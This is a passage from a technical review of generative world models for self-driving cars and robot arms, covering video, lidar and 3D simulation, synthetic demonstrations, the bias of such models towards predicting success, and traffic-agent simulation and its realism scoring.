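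In February 2026, Waymo announced its model, which adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo argues that this lets it simulate things its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo therefore has no recordings of its own to check these scenes against. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, and Waymo doesn't appear to have published any since. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 in October 2026.

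Other recent systems also generate seven camera views. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows videos of up to 45 seconds, and Xiaomi feeds the model's output to its driving software in closed-loop tests.

### Lidar and 3D occupancy

Many self-driving cars also rely on lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The distance to an object is ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time the pulse takes to return. For a van 20 metres away, t is 133 nanoseconds. A scan can be arranged as an image, with a row for each laser beam, a column for each direction and the distance as the pixel value, so that a model can generate it with the usual image-generation methods. The model also has to reproduce the gaps in a real scan. Wet tarmac reflects many pulses away from the sensor, and no pulse reaches the space behind the van.

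According to the 2026 survey *World Models*, most generative driving models still work mainly with images. It describes one exception, UniWorld, which predicts camera and lidar data from a shared latent, keeping the two consistent. *UniDriveDreamer* (2026) likewise proposes a single-stage model for several types of data. HelloWorld adds conditional lidar synthesis to its seven camera views, and Waymo used further training to transfer Genie 3's knowledge of video to lidar.

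How closely lidar generation is tied to video generation affects how errors appear. If the lidar stage takes the generated video as its input, a child wrongly missing from the video will probably be missing from the lidar too, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. With looser coupling, the child may appear in one sensor's output but not the other's. This mismatch is easier to detect, but it also makes the data unlike that from a working car.

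*3D occupancy* describes the scene independently of any sensor. It divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts whether each will be empty or occupied, often with a category such as "vehicle". A grid covering 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres, in 40-centimetre cells, has 640,000 cells, and the child fills about three of them. A planner can check for a collision by testing whether the car's future footprint overlaps an occupied cell. All sensors share one geometry, so the van's position is consistent across camera views. However, a plain occupancy grid has no colours, so it can't represent a red light or a painted stop line, and a policy that takes camera images still needs another model to generate them.

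### Reconstruction from recorded drives

Instead of generating a scene, engineers can rebuild one from a recorded drive. The leading method, *3D Gaussian splatting*, represents a street as a large number of soft, coloured blobs in space. An optimiser adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacities until they reproduce the recorded frames. To render a new view, the computer sorts the blobs along each line of sight from near to far and blends them:

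C = Σᵢ cᵢαᵢ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ),

where cᵢ is a blob's colour and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. All the cameras render the same blobs, so the views agree by construction, and lane markings stay where the recording showed them.

Reconstruction can't accurately show what the cameras never recorded. If the recorded car drove straight past the van, no camera captured the pavement behind it, and a simulated car that swings wide gets a view full of holes and smears. Waymo reports such breakdowns when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. Zheng and colleagues say that reconstruction reproduces driven trajectories accurately but can't handle large lane changes. Both companies are promoting generative alternatives, but the limitation they describe follows directly from how reconstruction works.

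A generator fills the same gap with invented content, such as a clean pavement behind the van, and nothing in the image distinguishes the invented part from the recorded part. Reconstruction therefore seems safer for a policy that stays close to the recorded path, while a policy that swerves or changes lanes needs generation. The two methods can also be combined. Russell and colleagues cite DriveDreamer4D, which generates video along new routes and then fits a splatting model to both the real and the generated footage.

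### Adding dangerous driving from a simulator

Generators are weakest on dangerous actions because recordings rarely contain them. In X-World's training data, 74.8% of the car's longitudinal behaviour is normal driving and 21.0% is standing still. Everything else, including hard acceleration, makes up the remaining 4.2%. A model trained on such data tends to predict safe outcomes, a problem that *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls survivorship bias.

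One of GAIA-2's examples may show this tendency. Its developers steered the car into oncoming traffic without specifying a speed. In the generated video, the car slowed down while veering across the road, and the oncoming vehicle swerved out of the way. Russell and colleagues present this as realistic behaviour, and it could be, but a model that had only learned that drivers avoid crashes would produce the same video.

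Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) addressed the shortage in *ReSim* by adding data from CARLA, a driving simulator where crashes cause no real damage. They combined about 4 million clips from OpenDV, a collection of online driving videos, with 85,000 clips from NAVSIM, which has precise records of the car's movement, and 88,000 from CARLA. In CARLA, one agent drove competently while another picked its steering and speed at random from preset values. CARLA supplied only 2% of all clips, and the random agent produced only some of those.

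ReSim adapts CogVideoX, a diffusion transformer that originally generated video from text. It takes nine past frames from the front camera, an optional command such as "turn left", and eight waypoints that mark the car's path over the next four seconds. It returns four seconds of video at 10 frames per second. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned from OpenDV to continue a video and follow commands.
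2. The researchers added NAVSIM and CARLA at 256 by 448 pixels. They froze the main network and trained only a waypoint encoder and a small add-on.
3. They trained the whole network at 512 by 896 pixels.

From the second stage on, the researchers hid the waypoints in half of the NAVSIM clips so the model could also predict without an action. They always kept the waypoints for CARLA, because a random agent's sudden swerves cannot be predicted from the earlier frames, and without the waypoints the model might have learned that cars leave the road for no reason.

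The researchers also changed the training objective. The standard diffusion loss scores each latent frame separately, so they added a term for motion:

L_dyn = Σⱼ Σᵢ (1/s) ‖(dᵢ₊ⱼ − dᵢ) − (xᵢ₊ⱼ − xᵢ)‖².

Here x is the real latent video, d is the prediction, s adjusts for the typical amount of motion, and j runs from one to four latent frames. The term penalises predictions in which, for example, a pedestrian looks right in every frame but moves wrongly between them. It has a weight of 0.1 in the total loss. The share of training examples with noise levels in the upper half of the range also rose from half to two-thirds, because at low noise a model can restore a frame by averaging its neighbours without learning how things move.

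Yang and colleagues measured action fidelity by comparing the car's path in the generated video with the intended path. A smaller difference means higher fidelity. They used 540 samples from Waymo's public dataset, which ReSim was not trained on.

| Video | No action given | Recorded driver's action given |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim without CARLA data | 1.47 | 1.18 |
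| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |

Real video scores 0.58 because the method that recovers a path from video is inexact. With the driver's action given, ReSim's error is 54% lower than Vista's. ReSim trained without CARLA simulator data already achieves about two-thirds of that improvement, so most of it comes from the base model, the other data and the training methods. Adding the simulator data lowers the error from 1.18 to 0.86.

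These figures cover only the actions of real, careful drivers. No real video of the dangerous actions exists for comparison, so people judged the results instead. ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the trajectory. That supports the central claim, but people can judge only whether a skid onto the pavement looks right, not whether the car would have left the road at that point.

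ReSim also generated better images than Vista and GEM. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, its FVD (lower is better) was 50.4, against 89.4 for Vista and 158.5 for GEM, even though ReSim, unlike the other two, had not trained on nuScenes. ReSim's scenes stayed recognisable in 30-second rollouts, while Vista's became oversaturated and unrecognisable.

Yang and colleagues then used ReSim to choose between actions. They trained a second network, Video2Reward, on CARLA videos to estimate how badly a drive broke the rules. Two driving policies each planned a path, ReSim generated the future that would follow from each path, and Video2Reward scored the results. The test used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which exactly one of the policies failed. Alone, the policies scored 47.7 and 47.2 on NAVSIM's driving metric. Choosing with ReSim raised the score to 74.1, or 69.7 without the CARLA data, and perfect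 choices would have given 94.2. Choosing with Vista's reward gave 59.2, worse than averaging the two paths (66.8).

ReSim can also drive by itself. It generates a video of the future without being given an action, and an inverse dynamics model works out the path that would produce that video. This method scored 86.6 on the NAVSIM benchmark, against 84.6 for the best earlier planner based on a world model. Replacing the generated video with real future video raised the score to 90.8, so errors in ReSim's video lower the score by about four points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that generation is still slow, and they did not train a policy inside the model.

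### Faults and what a system would learn from them

Russell and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA-2 occasionally produces inconsistent scenes, particularly in long or complex videos. When a perception system or planner is trained on such scenes, the errors it learns depend on the type of inconsistency.

GAIA-2's bounding boxes don't indicate which object they belong to, so the model has to infer whether boxes in successive frames describe the same van. If it infers wrongly, the van can change colour or disappear. A perception system trained on these videos may learn to stop tracking objects, including children, as soon as they are out of view, instead of continuing to estimate where they could be. A planner may learn that obstacles sometimes disappear if the car keeps going.

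**Meaningless road markings.** A distant lane line is a few pixels wide, much narrower than the image patch that one GAIA-2 latent covers. The decoder fills in plausible markings, which can include letters that spell nothing or an arrow that points both ways. This does more harm if the training labels come from the map that conditioned the video, because a detector trained to report a stop line where the image shows a smear learns to guess markings from their surroundings. On a real road, it might report the usual line at roadworks where a crew has painted a different one. A planner trained on the images alone may learn to give markings little weight.

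A generated scene may show red and green signals for the same lane at once, or a light that turns green and then red again within a second. A perception system could learn to rely on whichever signal is larger or nearer, and a planner could learn that red doesn't reliably mean stop. GAIA-2 has a subtler version of the problem. Given only a speed profile that starts from rest, it generated a British traffic light turning from red and amber to green. This helps create varied scenes, but in a closed loop it could reverse cause and effect. If a policy pulls away at a red light, the model may turn the light green to match, rewarding the policy for running the red. Past frames that show the red light should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

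Generated views from different cameras can disagree about where an object is. If the front and front-left views place a van in directions that differ by two degrees, the two positions are about 70 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres. A perception system normally uses the overlap between cameras to judge distance. If it is trained on inconsistent views, it may learn to rely on one camera and ignore the other, even when only the ignored camera shows a child. A planner that receives the resulting positions can learn to leave too little room, or to brake for a van that isn't in its path.

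**Ignored commands.** Yang and colleagues show Vista continuing along the road when the input command was to steer off it. The video may be flawless, so it would pass an image-quality check. This does little harm to a perception system that trains on single frames, but one that estimates the car's own movement from video would learn the wrong relation between steering and what the cameras show. The harm to a planner is greater. If the generated car stops before a crossing whether or not the planner brakes, a planner rewarded for speed will learn not to brake.

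## Generating robot scenes

A model that generates a robot arm's camera views has to predict how objects such as a cup, a cloth or a plug respond when the gripper touches them. By contrast, when a car drives past a parked van, the car's view changes but the van does not move.

Small errors matter far more in robot scenes than on the road. If a driving model places the van a centimetre too far to the left, it makes little difference. But *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a grasp that is off by a centimetre can push the object away, tip it over or let it slip. In an image 320 pixels wide that shows a metre of table, a centimetre is about three pixels, which is narrower than the patch one latent usually covers.

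The hand also tends to hide the contact from external cameras just as the fingers close. Weight, friction and softness help determine the outcome, but they become visible only through their effects, such as a cup starting to slip. Before that, a full cup can look the same as an empty one, and a wet handle much like a dry one.

### An action-conditioned model, step by step

Ctrl-World generates video for a Panda robot arm with one camera on its wrist and two beside the table. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapted it from Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on DROID, a public dataset of 95,599 recorded attempts at manipulation tasks in 564 scenes. About 19,000 of the attempts failed.

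The model generates roughly one second of video at a time. It converts each of the 15 commands that a policy has issued for that second into a pose (the position and orientation of the arm's end). It uses cross-attention to condition each future frame on the pose for that moment. A single code for the whole second would make it harder to tell whether the fingers closed before or after the hand reached a cup.

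Ctrl-World receives no measurements of where its cameras are, so it must infer from past frames how a movement in space will look in each view. *ViewDreamer* (2026) makes this easier for its model by drawing the gripper's pose into each camera's image, which requires calibrated cameras.

Ctrl-World puts the latents from all three cameras into one sequence and predicts them together. The external cameras show where the cup stands on the table, and the wrist camera shows whether it is between the gripper's fingers. Guo and colleagues report that models with only one external view can show an object snapping into a gripper that never touched it.

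Much of the table leaves the wrist camera's view whenever the arm moves. Ctrl-World keeps seven earlier frames, spaced one to two seconds apart, along with the arm's pose in each. When the arm returns to an earlier pose, the model can use the frame from that pose to fill in the view. But if the arm has moved a cup since then, the old frame shows it in the wrong place. *Mem-World* (2026) instead links earlier wrist views to small patches of surface, each with a position in space and time, so the model can look up the surfaces that are coming back into view.

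Guo and colleagues tested Ctrl-World by giving it the commands from 256 recorded clips and comparing ten seconds of generated video with the recordings. They used FVD (lower is better) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely the pixels match (higher is better).

| Version | External view: PSNR | External view: FVD | Wrist view: PSNR | Wrist view: FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
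| Full model | 23.56 | 97.4 | 19.18 | 127.1 |
| No memory | 23.06 | 105.5 | 18.84 | 133.1 |
| No separate pose for each frame | 21.20 | 122.7 | 15.69 | 179.1 |
| Views predicted separately | 21.27 | 127.5 | 15.94 | 158.1 |

Per-frame poses matter most for the wrist camera, which moves with the arm. Removing them lowers PSNR by 3.5 decibels, meaning the squared pixel error more than doubles. Memory adds less, perhaps because ten seconds is too short for the model to lose much information. Extra cameras don't always help. IRASim, an earlier model, had a worse FVD with several views (165.4) than with one (138.1).

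These scores average over the whole frame, and the cup fills only a small part of it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Ctrl-World is still imprecise about collisions, sliding and rotation, which decide whether a grasp works.

### Text, gestures and general simulators

An instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" specifies an outcome, while a sequence of commands specifies a movement. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the instruction as a high-level action and the commands as low-level actions. But a generator that works from the instruction alone can produce a video of any movement that completes the task. Lu and colleagues therefore regard such generators as visual planners rather than explicit models of dynamics. An engineer can use one to generate a video of the cup reaching the shelf, but not to predict what would happen if the gripper closed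 a centimetre too far to the left.

This&That adds pointing gestures to text instructions. A gesture can show which cup or shelf an instruction refers to, but it still doesn't specify how the robot's fingers should close.

UniSim, from 2023, was an early attempt at a general simulator that responds to a user's or robot's actions with video. Among its successors, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 handles video, language and actions in one family of models, and LingBot-VA generates future frames and robot commands together. DreamDojo learns from a large collection of first-person videos of people, which contain no robot commands. It does so through *latent actions*, which Lu and colleagues describe in the form

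uₜ ~ q(uₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, uₜ).

The first line infers a compact code u for the change between two successive frames with latents zₜ and zₜ₊₁. The second predicts the later frame from the earlier one and u. A hand lifting a cup and a gripper lifting a cup may get similar codes, which is how knowledge from human video can carry over to a robot.

Specialised models remain competitive on a narrow set of tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, by Wang, Syed and colleagues, presents a model that runs for ten minutes at 15 frames per second without visible collapse. In Robohub's article of the same title, the model's developers say that it can show a mug slipping from the gripper and isn't biased towards predicting success. That depends on the training data as well as the design, since a model can only learn what a slipping mug looks like from examples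 of slipping.

### Predicting in three dimensions

PointWorld represents a scene as points in space, whereas video models have to keep several camera images consistent without any explicit record of where things are. According to a summary published by RoboPapers, a podcast on robotics research, it makes predictions in 0.1 seconds, fast enough for a planner to keep replanning as the arm moves. With a single trained version of the model, one image of the scene and no demonstrations, a real Franka arm pushed rigid objects, handled deformable and jointed ones, and used tools.

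PointWorld's training relies on tracks that follow individual points from frame to frame, and such tracks become unreliable when a hand covers the object. 3D World Simulator, which *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) introduced in November 2026, doesn't need them. It works as follows:

1. Depth cameras supply up to 300,000 coloured points. Pads on the robot's fingertips add points that record touch, placed where the pads are in space.
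2. An encoder compresses the points into a grid of 32 by 16 by 32 cells, with eight numbers per cell. The workspace measures 52 by 32 by 28 centimetres, so each cell measures about 1.6 by 2 by 0.9 centimetres.
3. A network predicts the next grid from the last few grids and the robot's action, in a single pass. The system runs at 50 steps per second.
4. A decoder turns the grid back into fine particles. Each visual particle is a Gaussian blob, so a computer can render the scene from any camera position, including the moving wrist camera.

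To reduce drift, the developers train the network on its own predictions over K steps:

L = (1/K) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖²,

where z is the encoded real scene, ẑ is the prediction and γ is 0.95, which gives later steps slightly less weight. They compared the result with other models on six two-armed tasks, such as folding a cloth and inserting a plug, over 200 predicted steps. Object error in the table measures how far the predicted shape lies from the real one.

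| Model | Predicts in | PSNR (higher is better) | Object error | Touch error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos (2025 version) | Video | 18.51 | 16.64 | 0.135 |
| Robot4DGen | Video with geometry | 20.59 | 15.97 | 0.128 |
| Interactive World Simulator | Video | 12.59 | 17.69 | 0.207 |
| PointWorld | 3D points | — | 21.74 | 0.148 |
| ParticleFormer | 3D points | — | 20.23 | 0.151 |
| 3D World Simulator | 3D grid and particles | 23.24 | 11.52 | 0.081 |

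Both point-based models did worse than all the video models, so a 3D representation doesn't guarantee better geometry. Their predictions degraded particularly around hidden surfaces. For this comparison, the researchers extended Interactive World Simulator to predict depth and several camera views at once. Its low scores therefore don't necessarily conflict with its ten minutes of stable video, and they are little evidence of how well it does the job its developers built it for.

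3D World Simulator covers only one small workspace, with about two hours of recordings for each task. On objects absent from its training data, it still predicted shapes better than the point-based models, but the best of those models produced better images. Because it trains on squared error, as joint-embedding models do, when a cup could either slip or stay in the gripper, it may predict an average of the two outcomes.

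Touch prediction is probably its most useful addition, because it gives a policy information about contact that no camera supplies.

Other developers rebuild a real task as a simulation and then vary it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that changes the clutter, lighting, physics and camera positions of a reconstructed task to produce thousands of versions. The company reports, based on its own early results, that policies trained only in these simulations worked for hours on physical robots.

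### Synthetic demonstrations

Robots commonly learn from demonstrations in which a person steers the arm through a task many times. Generated video can replace some of that work. In DreamGen, the best-known example, a video model generates a robot carrying out a task from a starting image and an instruction. The video contains no motor commands, so another network, such as an inverse dynamics model, estimates them. A policy then trains on the images and estimated commands as if a person had recorded them. Guo and colleagues call such estimated commands "fake" because no robot executed them.

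Ctrl-World reverses the order, with a policy issuing commands and the model generating the video that should follow. The commands are therefore known exactly, and only the video may be wrong. Guo and colleagues used this to teach π0.5, a publicly released robot policy, to handle unfamiliar objects and instructions. They generated videos of 400 attempts per task, rewording the instructions and changing the arm's starting position to vary the policy's behaviour. People then watched the videos and kept the 25 to 50 that looked most clearly successful. After a short round of training on these, the policy's success rate on the real robot rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

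That is a large gain, but it mostly reflects better instruction following. The original policy often failed because it couldn't identify what to pick up, and a generated video shows quite reliably which object the arm approaches. Guo and colleagues don't expect the same method to improve the policy's physical skill on familiar instructions, because the world model doesn't simulate contact accurately enough.

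3D World Simulator provides some evidence on contact-heavy tasks. Its developers collected 100 demonstrations in the simulator and 100 on the real robot for each of three tasks, then trained four kinds of policy on each set. Policies trained on simulated and real demonstrations had about the same average success rate. On plug insertion, policies trained on simulated images and touch substantially outperformed those trained on real images without touch. The simulated touch signals were therefore accurate enough to be useful, at least for one plug and socket that appeared many times in the simulator's training data.

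### When a missed grasp becomes a success

The most dangerous fault in a generated demonstration is an object moving with a gripper that missed it. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a real robot tried and failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a clean lift with no visible defect. A filter for distorted images would keep this video because only its outcome is wrong.

Objects can also merge or vanish. Two touching cups may become one, or a small object that passes behind the hand may never reappear. Ordinary video models have no constraint that keeps the number of objects the same. 3D World Simulator reduces disagreement between views, but it also encodes the scene as a whole, without a separate record for each object, so it doesn't rule out either fault.

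A third fault is that an object stays still when the gripper pushes against it. Zhao and colleagues measured this in simulated scenes by tracking points on the gripper and the object over 16 generated frames. They compared five models with a baseline that repeats the first frame. The table gives the average error in pixels for three of the models, before and after further training on the Reforge dataset, which includes many failed grasps.

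| Model | Gripper, before | Gripper, after | Object, before | Object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated | 9.47 | — | 9.38 | — |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 5.87 | 2.12 | 9.07 | 6.51 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.63 | 2.25 | 9.60 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.54 | 7.61 | 9.57 | 11.62 |

Before the extra training, Cosmos 3 Nano predicted the gripper's movement 38% better than a still image would, but the object's movement only 3% better, as the object mostly stayed still in its predictions. The results for LingBot-VA and DreamDojo are less informative because both models failed to move even the gripper correctly. They may have been unfamiliar with this robot and its commands.

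Zhao and colleagues also tested how well Cosmos 3 Nano predicts the difference between the outcomes of two actions, which a planner needs in order to compare two grasps. They used pairs of attempts that began from the same image but involved different actions. The model's error was 21% higher than if it had predicted no difference.

Some models do better. *WMPO* (2025) reports that its model learned that a misaligned square won't fit over a stick, and rarely missed such failures. In one miss, the video was accurate until the last frame but didn't show the square getting stuck.

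The bias towards success can arise in the same way as in a driving model that shows the car stopping whatever action it receives. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, consider a dataset in which each situation x appears with only one action, a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) of the outcome, there is another that ignores the action,

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

and fits the data equally well. The result shows only that the data permit such a predictor. A trained network may still learn something about missed grasps from related situations.

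These imagined successes contaminate training data, and the usual filter, keeping only the successful videos, makes this worse because it selects for the model's mistakes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of real attempts, and the world model shows all of those correctly but also turns 30% of the failures into successes. Then 37% of the videos look successful, and nearly three-quarters of those are false. A policy trained on the filtered videos learns to close its gripper beside the cup, because in the videos that was enough to lift it. Estimating the commands from the video afterwards, as DreamGen does, wouldn't solve this, since the arm in the video does move to the wrong place.

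### Adding failed attempts to the data

Both Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues deliberately spoil good grasps, record what happens and train on the results. Zhao and colleagues do this in a simulator, shifting or rotating the gripper or changing when it closes. Their dataset has 62,125 simulated trajectories, and almost half of the segments used in training come from failures. The simulator also records where every object is, which allows an extra loss that concentrates on the contact:

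L = Σ M(ẑ − z)² / Σ M.

Here z is the latent of the real video, ẑ is the prediction, and M is a mask with high values around the object and gripper and low values elsewhere. Dividing by the mask's total keeps a small cup from counting less than a large table.

For Cosmos 3 Nano, the complete method reduced object error by 28%. The data alone accounted for 25 percentage points of that, so the special losses added little. Part of the gain probably came from the model adapting to the simulator, since gripper error fell even more. In a separate comparison that better isolates the effect of training on failures, replacing half of a training set of successful holds with failed grasps reduced object error on failed grasps by 18% but increased it by about 3% on successful holds. DreamDojo's object error rose after training, so the method doesn't work for every model. On real videos of failures, Zhao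 and colleagues measured only image similarity, which improved modestly.

Xu and colleagues used successful demonstrations to adapt Ctrl-World to a scene with a physical robot arm, then trained it on 90 failed attempts and 55 successful ones. They scored each prediction by whether the generated images were closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. Out of 30 failing action sequences, a model trained only on successes produced success-like images for 27, while the model also trained on failures did so for 10. Human raters checked 15 of the sequences and counted fewer false successes than the automatic scoring produced, with eight before the training on failures and none after it. The improvement is convincing for this one cup task, but it didn't clearly transfer to picking up a cube.

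The kind of failure used in training matters too. In simulation, Xu and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy, which predicts how likely an action is to succeed, on 140 failures of one of two kinds. Failures made by altering successful demonstrations raised the average gap between its scores for good and bad actions to 0.124, while failures from a policy's own attempts raised it to only 0.014. An altered demonstration shows the model two outcomes from the same starting point, and a predictor that ignores actions can't fit both. However, the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

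A model can also become pessimistic without becoming more accurate. On one set of longer simulated tasks, the repaired model rated only 2.5% of failed attempts as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successful attempts as failures. Training on failures can also damage Cosmos Policy's control, because the model generates actions as well as predictions. After 5,000 training steps on data that included failed grasps, it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. After 20,000 steps, it succeeded in 26.

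## Generating the movements of other road users

Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians move on their own and react to the car, so a simulated drive needs a model that controls them. Baraldi and colleagues class generating their movements as control generation, because the output is a set of trajectories. A scene generator can then render the trajectories as camera video.

The simplest alternative to generating movements is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded road users can't react. If the policy under test brakes for a crossing earlier than the recorded driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it. Waymo's *Sim Agents* sets a public task that avoids this problem. Given a map and one second of every road user's recorded movements, a model generates 32 possible futures of eight seconds each. Each future is *joint*, meaning that if one car slows, the car behind it responds within the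 same future.

Waymo requires entrants to separate the ego vehicle from everyone else:

p(ego, others | c) = ∏ₜ π(egoₜ | history, c) · p(othersₜ | history, c),

where c is the map and the initial tracks, and the history is everyone's position before time t. Neither factor depends on the other's current move, so engineers could in principle replace the policy π with new driving software and keep the same traffic model.

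### Steering diffusion with a traffic rule

*Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTG, which generates trajectories by diffusion. It removes noise from a sequence of accelerations and turning rates over 100 steps. A simple vehicle model then computes the resulting positions and speeds, which prevents a generated car from sliding sideways. In a test without the vehicle model, the share of vehicles that collided or left the road rose from 16% to at least 61%.

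By default, CTG imitates recorded drivers. To steer it, an engineer supplies a score r that is higher for more suitable trajectories, and CTG treats a trajectory as suitable with probability proportional to exp(r). By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a trajectory, given that it is suitable, is its ordinary log-probability plus r and a constant. The gradient of r therefore gives the direction in which to shift each denoising step:

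τᵏ⁻¹ ~ N(μ + Σg, Σ), with g = ∇_μ r(f(s₀, μ), μ).

Here τᵏ⁻¹ is the slightly cleaner action sequence, μ is the mean the model would otherwise have used, Σ is the noise covariance, s₀ is the vehicle's current state and f is the vehicle model. CTG limits the size of each shift, generates several candidates and keeps the one with the best score. The simulated car carries out the first few actions, and CTG replans twice a second.

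The scores come from *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A speed limit for one car is

φ = □(vₜ < v_limit),

where □ means "always". Each formula has a *robustness*, a number that measures how well a trajectory satisfies it:

ρ(φ) = minₜ (v_limit − vₜ).

With a limit of 9 metres per second, a car that drives at 8, 10 and then 8.5 has a robustness of −1, its smallest margin below the limit. The gradient comes from the fastest moment, so the guidance reduces the acceleration leading up to it. For "eventually", robustness is the maximum over time instead of the minimum. Engineers can also nest the operators. CTG's stop-sign rule, for example, requires that a car in the stop zone eventually stands still there for a set time.

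Zhong and colleagues tested CTG on 100 scenes of 20 seconds. With the speed-limit rule, the average violation fell from 1.38 to 0.02, and the share of vehicles that collided or left the road fell from 30% to 16%. With a rule against leaving the road, the violation score fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the share of vehicles that collided or left the road rose to 46%. Pushing vehicles away from the road's edge may well have pushed them into each other.

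### From a written request to an objective

Few test engineers want to write temporal logic, so *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, CTG++, in which GPT-4 writes the objective. GPT-4 receives a request, helper functions for handling coordinates and a few worked examples. It returns a loss function as code, and the gradient of that function guides the denoising. For the request "vehicle A should collide with vehicle B", a suitable loss could be the smallest distance between the two vehicles.

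CTG++ also denoises all vehicles together, whereas CTG generates each vehicle's trajectory separately and coordinates them only through the guidance. Given the same GPT-4 loss for the collision request, both models produced the collision. In the published example, CTG's crash happened off the road, and an uninvolved vehicle followed an unrealistically curvy path. CTG++'s crash happened on the road while vehicle A was turning right. Over the whole test, 26% of CTG++'s vehicles collided or left the road, compared with 36% of CTG's. This measure counts any collision, so it doesn't separate requested crashes from accidental ones.

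The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's code can have the wrong meaning and that CTG++ cannot detect this automatically. *Controllable Traffic Simulation through LLM-Guided Hierarchical Reasoning and Refinement* (2024) adds a step that revises the objective when trajectory generation fails. This step may not help when the objective misstates the request but generation still succeeds.

In LCTGen, a language model produces a scene description instead of an objective. The 2024 review *World Models* explains that LCTGen encodes the text as a numerical description, finds a suitable map, and then predicts the vehicles' positions and movements. Engineers could check the description before running the simulation. Some newer models also accept other inputs, such as sketches in *ECoSim* (2026).

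### Predicting movement as tokens

Other traffic models are autoregressive, like GAIA-1, but their tokens stand for short movements instead of image patches. At each step, the model predicts every road user's next token from the map and everyone's earlier movements. GUMP, from 2024, is an early example, and SMART is the basis for several of the current leading models. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) use a version of SMART whose tokens each cover half a second, so an eight-second future takes only 16 tokens per road user. They acknowledge that using such long tokens may make the traffic less responsive. At 10 metres per second, a car travels five metres within one token.

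SMART originally learned from recorded histories, so it has the same exposure bias as video models. Ahmadi and colleagues reduce this by training it on its own rollouts. They reward rollout i with

Rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ M₋ⱼ − M₋ᵢ,

where N is the number of rollouts and M₋ᵢ is the realism score of the group without rollout i. The reward is positive if removing the rollout would lower the group's score by more than average.

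They also trained the model to drive towards chosen points on the map. The share of road users that missed their goal fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, with almost no loss of realism. This kind of control requires extra training, whereas an engineer can give CTG a new rule at run time.

### What the realism score measures

Waymo used the task for an annual competition, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The scoring covers features such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. For each feature, the scoring method estimates a distribution from the 32 generated futures and uses it to find the probability of what happened in the recording. The final score is a weighted average of the results, and higher is better.

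In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) compare results under the 2025 rules, including those of their model, CNeVA. The last column gives the average distance from the recorded trajectories to the closest generated ones.

| Model | Method | Realism | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Everyone keeps moving as before | 0.3985 | 7.51 |
| SceneDiffuser | Diffusion | 0.7030 | 1.77 |
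| CNeVA | Flow matching, steerable by driving style | 0.7145 | 1.80 |
| VBD | Diffusion | 0.7200 | 1.47 |
| SMART-R1 | Tokens | 0.7855 | 1.30 |
| Recorded future | Upper reference | 0.8330 | 0 |

Token models score highest, and the best is within 0.05 of the recorded future's score. In a separate comparison that gave every model the full score for obeying traffic lights, Ahmadi and colleagues' model scored 0.7867 and GUMP scored 0.7596. Ahmadi and colleagues caution that scores may be levelling off partly because the metric is inadequate.

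The score doesn't include a collision rate, and this omission matters a great deal for safety. If a car crashes in one of its 32 futures, the estimated probability of the recorded safe drive is still about 31/32, or 0.97. But one crash in 32 eight-second drives is a crash about every four minutes. The score does give collisions extra weight, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes, but a model can still get a high total with many collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a small version of SMART had the best realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than agents that had learned by driving among copies of themselves.

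Rewarding safe driving doesn't make simulated traffic more realistic. When Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded SMART only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, its realism score fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786.

### Traffic that is too careful or too hostile

Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. A policy that minimises expected harm should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above one in 1,000. If simulated children never step out from behind a van, the policy learns to pass at full speed, even if real children step out one time in twenty. It would also pass every test in the same simulated traffic.

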